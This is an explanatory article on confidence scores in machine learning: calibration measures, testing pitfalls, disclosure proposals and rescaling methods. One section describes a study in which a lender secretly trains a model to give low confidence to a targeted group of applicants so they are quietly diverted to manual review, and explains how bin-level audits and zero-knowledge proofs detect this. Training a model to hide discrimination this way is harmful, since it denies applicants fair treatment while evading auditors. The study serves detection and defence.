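# Confidence scores for machine-learning outputs: measuring, showing and disclosing them, and proposals to make disclosure compulsory

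## What a confidence score is and what could be disclosed

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an output to show how likely it is to be right, such as "78%" beside the label "pizza" under a photograph. Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they make mistakes. Image classifiers mislabel pictures, face-matching systems mistake one person for another, and language models produce fluent but false statements. A score that tracked those mistakes would let people accept the answers that are probably right and check the others. But many products show no score, and many others show one that does not match how often the product is right. Researchers and professional bodies have therefore begun to ask what makers should disclose about their systems' errors, and whether the law should require that disclosure.

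### From a picture to a percentage

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog and fox. The picture enters as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. A neural network, the usual model for this work, passes those numbers through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one raw score (a "logit") for each class. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the raw scores z₁ to zₙ into shares, where the share for class k is

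pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax takes the exponential of each raw score, which makes every term positive, and divides it by the total, so that the shares sum to one. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax gives 11.4% cat, 84.4% dog and 4.2% fox, and the user sees "dog, 84%".

The formula doesn't take into account how often the classifier is right, even though those shares look like probabilities. If the raw scores were doubled to 4, 8 and 2, the answer would still be "dog" and the classifier's accuracy would be unchanged, but the display would read 98%.

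Training tends to push scores in that direction. A program adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the share that softmax gave to the correct class. The penalty is 0.17 for a share of 84% and 0.02 for a share of 98%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the penalty by raising the network's confidence. The network still makes mistakes on new pictures, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy. They compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's two figures nearly matched. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.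 According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), most later models are only slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and become more so as the data become less similar to it.

A classifier also gives scores to pictures that belong to none of its classes. Given a photograph of a teapot, the cat, dog and fox classifier still produces three shares that sum to one. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, ran a common object-finding program on a picture of okonomiyaki, a Japanese savoury pancake for which the program had no class. It labelled parts of the dish "bowl" at 73% and "pizza" at 78%. Another program scored a dog as 61% "carnivorous" and 44% "dog". The wider class should score at least as high, since every dog is a carnivore, but 44% is oddly low for an obvious dog.

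### Calibration, accuracy and telling easy cases from hard ones

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are right. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs with 80% confidence in each label. If eight labels are right, its confidence matches the results. If only five are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident. A perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence would match its results at every level, so 60% of the outputs it marked 60% would be right. Ten cases are too few to test calibration, because chance alone would give a calibrated classifier some number other than eight in about 70% of such batches. Statisticians have several numerical measures of calibration, all of which need far more data.

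Calibration describes groups of cases. A single photograph either shows a dog or does not, so a score of 80% means that about four-fifths of the answers given that score should be right. Scores can be calibrated overall but not for each group of people. If a product's 80% scores are right nine times in ten for men and seven times in ten for women, and equal numbers of each receive that score, the scores are calibrated overall but too low for men and too high for women.

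Accuracy is a separate property, and so is the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. Imagine four classifiers that give the same answers for ten photographs but attach different confidence scores to them. All four are right on the five easy photographs and on three of the five hard ones, so each has an accuracy of 80%.

| Classifier | Score on each easy photograph | Score on each hard photograph | Calibrated? | Separates easy from hard? |
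|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Yes | No |
| B | 99% | 99% | No, too high | No |
| C | 99% | 90% | No, too high on the hard ones | Yes |
| D | 100% | 60% | Yes | Yes |

Classifier C is still of some use, because a clinic could send the half of the photographs with lower scores to a specialist and catch both mistakes. But anyone who took the 90% literally would expect far fewer than two errors. Classifier A's scores match its accuracy, but they don't help the clinic decide which photographs to check.

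Classifier A is like a weather forecaster who always states the base rate, meaning how common the event is overall. A 1965 US Weather Bureau instruction, reprinted in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966), uses Salt Lake City as its example. If rain or snow falls there on 20% of February days, a forecaster who announces 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecast to choose a dry day. A forecaster who announced "dry" every morning would be 80% accurate and no more useful. The instruction says that to do better, forecasters must go above 20% on days with rain or snow and below 20% on dry days, a quality it calls resolution. It adds that forecasts for more distant days should move closer to the base rate, which is the right figure for someone who knows nothing more.

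### The precedent of rain forecasts

The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing probabilities of rain in 1955, and government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, according to Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. They date the nationwide programme to 1965, while the glossary entry *Probability of precipitation* gives 1966. Records in Diemer show that forecasters, at least in the western states, practised on unpublished forecasts from October 1965 to March 1966, which may explain the difference.

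George Cressman, the bureau's director of National Meteorological Services, explained the change in a memorandum of June 1965. He wanted the public to know how uncertain each forecast was. Statistics on past performance could supply reliable measures, but he thought laymen found them hard to understand or use, and he preferred "the language of probability". Winkler and Murphy add that a number carries more information than a phrase such as "a slight chance of rain".

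The bureau trained its forecasters before it published anything. Local offices recorded the squared error of each practice forecast, and some plotted how often it rained after each stated probability. Their forecasts for the first 36 hours beat the base rate by an average of 21% on the bureau's error score. For 36 to 72 hours, the margin fell to 6%. The forecasters also gave high probabilities too often.

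Later checks found good calibration, with some exceptions. In St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, fourteen forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts that Winkler and Murphy judged "quite reliable". Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined about 986,000 National Weather Service forecasts from November 2008 to October 2009. One day ahead, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 90% were well calibrated, but after forecasts of 40% to 80% it rained more often than predicted. The researchers counted missing figures as 0% because the service's website did not display the lowest probabilities. This lowers the average forecast but cannot explain the error in the middle of the range. They also found that The Weather Channel, a commercial provider, deliberately avoided forecasting 50% because it expected viewers to see that as an admission of ignorance, and that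 this policy significantly degraded its forecasts.

Even forecasters disagreed about what a forecast's chance of rain referred to. Officially, it was the chance of at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at a point in the forecast area, averaged over the area. In a survey of almost 700 government forecasters, 40.1% preferred that definition and 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which can be much higher. A confidence score for a photograph's label also needs a clear definition of "right", which might mean the correct breed or just "dog".

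Rain forecasts are easier to check than many machine-learning outputs because a gauge shows within days whether it rained. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that people have evaluated in detail. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and an employer who rejects an applicant on a program's advice may never learn whether the advice was good.

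### Three kinds of disclosure

Cressman was choosing between two ways to admit error: a record of past performance and a probability on each forecast. People who ask for disclosure in machine learning want both, plus a description of the training data, the examples developers used to build the model. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) covers all three. The society wants UK government departments to quantify and communicate the uncertainty in model outputs, and suppliers to describe how representative their training data are and what limitations they know of. It also warns that a single accuracy figure without a measure of uncertainty can mislead.

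A statement about a product's accuracy is easily mistaken for a statement about a particular output. If a hospital were told that a classifier is 92% accurate, give or take two points, it would learn something about a year's scans but very little about any one of them. *Self-Supervised Stacked Masked Denoising Autoencoder (S2MDAE) for Brain MRI Denoising*, which describes a classifier for brain scans, is unusually explicit about this. It reports confidence intervals for the classifier's accuracy and explains that they do not measure the uncertainty of any single diagnosis or show whether the softmax scores are calibrated.

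The person using the system has the most direct need for a score on each output, because they have to decide about the scan on the screen. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study on chest X-rays, radiologists named the confidence level of each finding among the most essential things to display, along with a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Their interest in the confidence level varied, and one cared mainly about the heatmap.

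Buyers decide before they have any outputs to look at, so they need to know the system's measured accuracy on cases like their own, and enough about the training data to judge whether their cases resemble it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from European specialists in medical imaging, describes radiologists' current position as "buyer beware" because vendors have no standard way of reporting metrics and customers have to work out what the metrics mean.

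People affected by a model's output, such as patients or job applicants, usually see neither the confidence score nor the sales documents. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, argue that patients have a right to know whether a product is safe and effective for people like them. Their example is a melanoma detector trained mostly on white skin, which may fail on dark skin. Accuracy figures for each group would expose this problem, though an overall figure would not, and a description of the training data would at least give reason to suspect it. Regulators need all of this information in a form that lets them compare products. The Royal Statistical Society says they must also have the statistical skill to judge whether a company's evidence means anything.

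The three disclosures also depend on one another. A score of 80% means that about 80% of outputs with that score should be correct, and only test results can show whether this is true. Those results apply to a new hospital only to the extent that its patients resemble the people in the test.

### What developers disclose in practice

Valdenegro-Toro's 2021 review is the best-known complaint that computer vision researchers neglect the uncertainty in their models' outputs. It lists 16 applications, including pedestrian tracking, fruit-picking robots and the detection of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Fifteen have "None" in the column for uncertainty methods. The developers of the other, a breast-cancer detector, combined several models to improve its performance but did not use disagreement among the models to warn the doctor.

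Valdenegro-Toro picked the small sample by hand for popularity and social interest. The standard was also strict, because "None" meant that the developers had used no method designed to estimate what the model does not know. According to the review, several of these programs still produced scores, though uncalibrated ones. The review therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, namely that developers of prominent applications often left the scores as they came out of the network. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) still writes that most models in practical use cannot answer "I don't know", but gives no new count.

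Two newer counts come from medical imaging. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed 126 classification papers from a leading 2023 conference. Of these, 72.4% reported accuracy and 3.3% reported expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. More than half gave no uncertainty for their performance figures. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, found that 28 of 91 studies published in 2025 (30.8%) reported calibration in some form. Their search terms favoured papers that mention bias or validation, so the true rate in the field may be lower. Of the 28, 25 drew a calibration curve and only two gave the expected calibration error, which suggests that the first study's 3.3% leaves out some papers that checked calibration another way.

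*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) catalogued 104 image-reading products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by October 2023. By far the most common output was a plain yes or no. Most of the products sort a queue of scans for urgent attention, and the doctor sees only whether the program has flagged a case. Numerical scores appeared mainly in products that help with diagnosis. *Is a score enough?* notes that radiology scores vary from one system to another and that vendors reveal little about how they generate them.

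Public information on the other two disclosures is also patchy. Fehr and colleagues searched for public documents on 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. They found performance results for ten and the locations of the training data for five.

A product can be fit for use without a confidence score. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) covers 41 methods for lining up flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans, none of which estimates its uncertainty for each case. The review calls this a missed opportunity rather than a barrier to clinical use, because hospitals used older alignment software for years without such estimates. With an estimate for each case, the software could flag likely failures instead of leaving staff to find them afterwards.

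## Measuring whether a confidence score is accurate

A buyer can check a classifier's confidence scores by collecting many outputs and counting how many were right at each stated confidence level, much as the Weather Bureau checked its rain forecasts.

### Comparing stated confidence with results

The tester first needs a set of labelled cases, inputs for which someone has established the right answer without using the system. The developer must not have trained the system on them, because a system usually does better on cases it has learned from than on new ones. The cases should also resemble those the system will meet in use. For a hospital, a random sample of its own recent scans is better than a public collection of clear examples. If the developer also uses labelled cases to adjust the scores (see the next section), those must be separate from the cases used to measure accuracy. In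 *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) divided 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, into 20,000 for adjusting the scores, 5,000 for deciding how to group them and 25,000 for the final measurement.

The tester then runs the system on each case, records the answer and its score, and groups answers with similar scores into "bins". For each bin, the tester compares the average score with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers at only three levels of confidence.

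| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points would lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident at every level. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not display how many cases each bin holds, so a point based on five cases looks the same as one based on 500. A bar chart alongside the diagram can show the counts.

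Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. For the 1,000 answers above, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

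ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a tester should report average confidence and accuracy beside it. In the example, average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 74.5%. The nine-point difference equals the ECE because every gap between confidence and accuracy is in the same direction. If the classifier had been overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the difference would have been smaller than the ECE.

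An average can also hide a large error in a bin with few answers. For uses where such an error would be serious, Valdenegro-Toro suggests the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (ten points in the example). Chance affects this figure more than it affects the ECE, because one bin with a handful of cases can determine it.

### What the Brier score and log loss add

A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be of little help. This would be true of the one in the example if it displayed 74.5% beside every answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case among models that classify satellite and aerial images. A crude baseline built on random image filters was right 73.9% of the time, while models pretrained on such images averaged 84.7%. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.039 and 0.034.

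The Brier score and log loss reflect the difference because they are calculated from each answer separately. To calculate the Brier score, the tester counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the result and averages over all answers. A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Log loss averages the kind of penalty used in training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A right answer at 95% adds 0.05 and a wrong one adds 3.0. Lower is better for both.

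The table compares three ways of scoring the same 1,000 answers.

| Scores displayed | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80% and 95%, as in the example | 0.09 | 0.185 | 0.577 |
| 74.5% beside every answer | 0 | 0.190 | 0.568 |
| 55%, 70% and 85%, matching the results | 0 | 0.176 | 0.532 |

The third set of scores, which is calibrated and also separates easy cases from hard ones, does best on both measures. The overconfident scores do slightly better than the uniform 74.5% on the Brier score, because they at least put the answers in the right order, but they do worse on log loss, which penalises the 75 wrong answers at 95% more heavily. The log loss penalty for a wrong answer is 6.9 at 99.9% confidence and infinite at 100%, while the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. Log loss is therefore the stricter test where a confident mistake would be dangerous, but one mislabelled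 test case can dominate the result.

Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Neither measures calibration alone. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a term for how well the scores separate the cases. In the example, calibration error accounts for only 0.0085 of the 0.185. Most of the rest reflects how hard the cases are. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin gets a Brier score of 0.25, and nobody could do better. A Brier score of 0.185 therefore means little unless the buyer can compare it with another system's score on the same cases.

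ECE and the Brier score sometimes move in opposite directions. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of nine models that read photographs of the eye, reports one such case. Adjusting the confidence scores lowered every model's ECE on both sets of test images, but it raised one model's Brier score on one of the sets from 0.180 to 0.190. The adjustment may have merged scores that had helped to separate easy cases from hard ones.

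ECE also usually covers only the system's top answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis that assigns a 50% probability to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient cares a great deal about whether the 10% is right, but the usual ECE tests only the 50%. Evaluators can instead measure calibration for each class separately or, as Lehmann and colleagues did, calculate the Brier score over all the classes. That version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so buyers should ask which one a vendor has used.

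### How many cases a test needs

A small test gives uncertain results even if its procedure is perfect. When a system is right with probability p, the share of right answers in a sample of n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, that share falls within roughly two standard errors of p. For a claim of 90%, the margins are as follows.

| Cases tested at 90% confidence | Margin either way |
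|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 3,500 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The figures in the table also apply to a single level of confidence. A test of 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten levels has only 100 at each, which is too few to tell whether outputs scored at 90% are right 90% of the time or 86%.

In the worked example, the same arithmetic gives a margin of about three points for the 500 answers at 95% confidence. Only 85% of them were right, so the classifier is clearly overconfident there. It is also overconfident at 80%, where 70% were right, with a margin of about five points. But at 60% there were only 200 answers, and 55% were right, with a margin of about seven points. A perfectly calibrated classifier could easily have produced that result.

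These margins assume that the cases are independent. Ten scans of the same patient or a hundred successive frames of one video carry much less information than the same number of unrelated images. A tester who counts them as independent cases will make the result look more certain than it is.

### How bins and small samples distort the error

Most classifiers give scores anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the tester has to choose the bins, and that choice changes the ECE. Wide bins can make the ECE too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one bin covers scores from 90% to 100%. Half its answers have a score of 91% and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a score of 99% and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin's gap is zero, although every score in it is wrong by eight points.

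Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from the effects of chance, grouping scores into bins can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. They then tested an ImageNet classifier whose scores they had already adjusted. With 15 bins, a common choice, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice as high.

Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated system look badly calibrated, especially in a small test. With few answers in each bin, the share right differs from the stated confidence by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives each answer 80%, the expected gap is about ten percentage points in a bin of ten answers, three in a bin of 100 and one in a bin of 1,000.

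The effect of chance also depends on accuracy, because results vary most when a system is right about half the time, and this can distort comparisons between models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one type of image classifier after adjusting their scores. The more accurate versions seemed better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used.

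The right number of bins varies from test to test. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that distortion from chance is negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes and uses another method, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

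Testers must also choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers. Equal widths can leave most bins nearly empty. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 gave most of its answers one of a few scores, such as 95 or 100 out of 100. Changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the measured ECE by up to about 13% of its value for the same answers and scores.

Some newer measures avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a second model to predict outcomes from the scores, then compares its predictions with the scores. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses a cumulative measure, which sorts the answers by score and finds the range of scores over which the difference between scores and outcomes adds up to the largest total. Dividing that total by the number of answers gives the size of the error. Dividing that error by the variation expected by chance gives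 the strength of the evidence for it.

In the worked example, the size of the error is 0.09 and the evidence figure is 8.2. A well-calibrated system would average about 1.6 in a large test, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a test of only 50 cases, the same error would give an evidence figure of 1.8, which could easily be luck. An ECE figure alone does not distinguish between these situations, so a vendor who reports one should also give the number of cases and an interval for the result.

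### Calibration within groups of people

Errors can cancel between groups of people, just as they can within a bin, and using more bins does not prevent this. For the product whose 80% scores were too low for men and too high for women, the measured error is zero when both sexes are pooled but ten points when each is measured separately.

Multicalibration requires scores to match results at every level of confidence within each of many groups, including overlapping ones. A product might have to be calibrated for women, for people over 70 and for women over 70. The idea comes from research on fairness in algorithms. Tax and colleagues measure multicalibration by calculating how strong the evidence of miscalibration is in each group and reporting the strongest result.

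They say companies have seldom used multicalibration because earlier methods required someone to list every group in advance, became slow when the list was long, and could make a model's other results worse. Their method needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country, and searches for the combinations in which the scores are wrong. Meta, where most of the team works, uses it on hundreds of models. In a comparison on more than 120 models, it lowered the ECE of 86.0% of them, so the benefit was not confined to particular groups.

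Testing many groups takes a lot of data. With ten levels of confidence, 20 separate groups and 100 cases for each combination, a tester needs 20,000 labelled cases. Even then, when the system's stated confidence is 90%, the accuracy measured for each group has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a perfectly calibrated system would also fail about ten of the 200 comparisons by chance.

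Even if a tester checks many groups, a person who sees a score still has to know which cases it refers to. A score of 70% refers to all the cases that received it, but the user doesn't know what the others look like, and they may not resemble the case on the screen. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, argue that this makes the promise of calibration meaningless to the user for most complex models. They recommend using only a few different scores, each for a set of cases that a person can describe. A decision tree can do this by sorting cases with a series of simple questions. Their criticism is strongest for a user who wants to understand one case. A hospital that decides how many scans to send for a second opinion can use calibrated scores without knowing what the scans have in common.

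### What researchers have found in image models

The belief that neural networks are overconfident comes in large part from measurements by Guo and colleagues in 2017. Most of their networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network reached 16.5% on CIFAR-100, while two networks that classified ImageNet photographs had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models and found that some of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best included the Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The amount of training data did not explain the improvement. When the researchers trained one model on about 300 million pictures instead of 1.3 million, its expected calibration error (ECE) after adjustment stayed at about 0.018. They suspected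 that the design of the network mattered more.

The researchers also asked how much a buyer should care about small differences in calibration. In one comparison, a model's error rate was eight percentage points lower than another's, but its ECE was 0.009 worse. They assumed that each model could pass its least confident cases to a person at a fixed cost. The more accurate model was cheaper overall unless it passed on more than 70% of cases.

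Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer designs were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. In medicine, underconfidence is often the safer fault because it sends more cases to a doctor, but it also wastes the doctor's time.

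The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. ConvNeXt and an older convolutional network, which both scan a picture with small filters, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four kinds of image. A vendor's calibration figure for everyday photographs is therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated a medical product is, even if the product uses the same kind of network.

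Studies also disagree about particular designs. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found ConvNeXt better calibrated than the Vision Transformer on ImageNet, the reverse of Hekler and colleagues' result. It also found that CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, was overconfident, although Minderer and colleagues had judged it well calibrated for its accuracy. Differences in training and in the choice of bins may explain some of this disagreement. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adapting CLIP to a task by tuning its text prompts can make it underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on new ones.

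Training on a large general collection seems to improve calibration overall. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammography and wildlife photography. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both on familiar data and on data from other places, scanners or populations.

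A model that is well calibrated on clean images can become poorly calibrated in use. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained models on satellite and aerial images, where the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.035. When they added artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% at the heaviest level, and the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because the models were overconfident. The models' ranking on clean images barely predicted which would be best calibrated under cloud. The researchers also searched 152 papers that introduced models of this kind, and none reported a measure of calibration.

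These figures come from scores that the networks calculate internally. Models that state their confidence in words do worse. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most models that answered questions about pictures had an ECE above 0.25 in more than half of the tests.

### Checking a vendor's figure

A vendor can lower the ECE without improving the product. Using a few wide bins lets errors cancel, and showing nearly the same score beside every answer can bring the ECE close to zero. Easy test cases also lower it. Guo and colleagues' network for reading house numbers had an ECE of only 0.44%, but it misread just 2% of the pictures, which left little room for overconfidence. A vendor might also adjust the scores on the same cases it uses for the test, or leave out cases the system didn't answer.

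A buyer can expose much of this by asking for a table like the one above for the 1,000 answers, showing how many answers were given at each level of confidence and how many were right. Anyone can then recalculate the accuracy and the ECE and add the margins of error. The buyer also needs to know where the cases came from, who labelled them and how many the vendor excluded. Separate tables for the main groups of people would reveal errors that cancel out when the groups are combined.

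The stronger check is to run the product on the buyer's own cases. A hospital could take 1,000 recent scans at random, have specialists label them before they see the product's answers, and keep the scans from the vendor until the test is over. Such a test would give useful figures for the whole set and for the most common levels of confidence, but not for small groups.

An outsider can measure whether a product's confidence scores are accurate only if the product reveals them, and many radiology products display just a yes or no. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a partial workaround, which estimates calibration error from answers that reveal only whether a score is above a chosen threshold. The tester must be able to change the threshold, so the method does not help with a product whose threshold is fixed.

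### Lowering confidence to refuse people

An institution could gain from an underconfident system, although overconfidence is the more usual worry. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. When the lender's model has low confidence, it gives no decision and the applicant is sent to a slow manual review. If the lender secretly lowers the model's confidence for the people it does not want, many of them may give up. Regulators would see few rejections, and the lender could describe the delays as caution.

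The researchers showed that this is possible by building such a system, called Mirage. They trained the model normally on most cases. For the chosen group, they trained it to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a small extra share for the correct one, so it still gave the right answer but with low confidence. In a test on loan data, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of all cases. Accuracy for these people was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing wrong.

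A calibration test can reveal the change, because answers that are right more than 90% of the time should not have scores near 60%. But the overall ECE on the loan data rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which is still lower than for many image models whose scores have not been altered. The error was much larger, at 0.114, in the bin that held the altered scores. An auditor who checks each bin is therefore far more likely to notice the manipulation than one who checks only the average.

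The lender might refuse to let an auditor inspect its model, or might show the auditor a different one. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a particular model, which it cannot later change. It then runs the model on a reference set of labelled cases and proves that each score came from that model. Finally, it proves whether the gap in every bin is below a limit set by the auditor, who learns only whether the model passed.

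The time and communication a proof requires depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case in the loan data, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the researchers gave figures of 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case. An audit of 1,000 faces would take almost four days on the same equipment.

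The proof guarantees that the calculation is correct, but not that the reference set contains the right cases. As the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the set, the manipulation became steadily harder to detect, and an audit that included none of them would find no evidence of it. A random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would include only about 22 from the targeted group. Examining those 22 separately could be enough to reveal a gap of 30 points, but the auditor would first have to suspect that particular combination of age, credit score and loan purpose. An audit is cheaper if the institution supplies the reference set itself, but the auditor then has to trust it not to leave out the targeted group.

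A model can fail the audit without anyone having meant to discriminate, since models often become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. An applicant wrongly sent for manual review suffers the same delay whether or not the miscalibration was deliberate.

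## Correcting a confidence score and knowing when it fails

Developers can often correct an overconfident classifier without retraining it, by fitting a formula that converts its scores into new ones. They fit the formula on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the classifier did not learn from. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) point out that if a classifier separates its training cases perfectly, a formula fitted on those cases would turn every score into 0% or 100%.

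### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before softmax turns the scores into shares:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

For the picture with raw scores of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for fox, the shares change as follows.

| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
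| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

A temperature above one lowers the top score, and a temperature below one raises it, which suits the underconfident networks described in the previous section. Dog stays first, cat second and fox third at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

To choose T, a program tries different values on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Guo and colleagues found that this search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. If the overconfident classifier in the previous section's example had only two classes, a temperature of 1.7 would change its scores of 60%, 80% and 95% to 56%, 69% and 85%, close to the shares of cases it got right (55%, 70% and 85%). The developer would still have to confirm the improvement on new cases.

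A buyer can apply the same correction without access to the network, provided the product gives the share for every class. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the logarithms of the shares can replace the raw scores.

Temperature scaling works well when a classifier is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. It uses one number to move every top score in the same direction, so it cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 60%. It also cannot help when scores are too high for one class or group of patients and too low for another.

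### Platt scaling

For a system that answers yes or no, such as a detector for one disease, a developer can fit two numbers instead of one. Platt scaling converts the raw score z into the probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

where a stretches or shrinks the scores and b shifts them all up or down. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes.

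The offset b can correct an error that temperature scaling cannot. Suppose a detector gives some scans a 50% chance of showing disease, but only 30% of them do. A score of 50% corresponds to a raw score of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. An offset of −0.85 would lower the score to 30%. If the product reports disease whenever the score exceeds 50%, the offset would also change some answers from yes to no.

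Platt scaling needs little data because it fits only two numbers. To guard against overconfidence from small samples, Platt replaced the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. If the calibration set has ten diseased cases, the target for each is 11/12 instead of 1, so the formula is less likely to produce near-certainty from a handful of examples.

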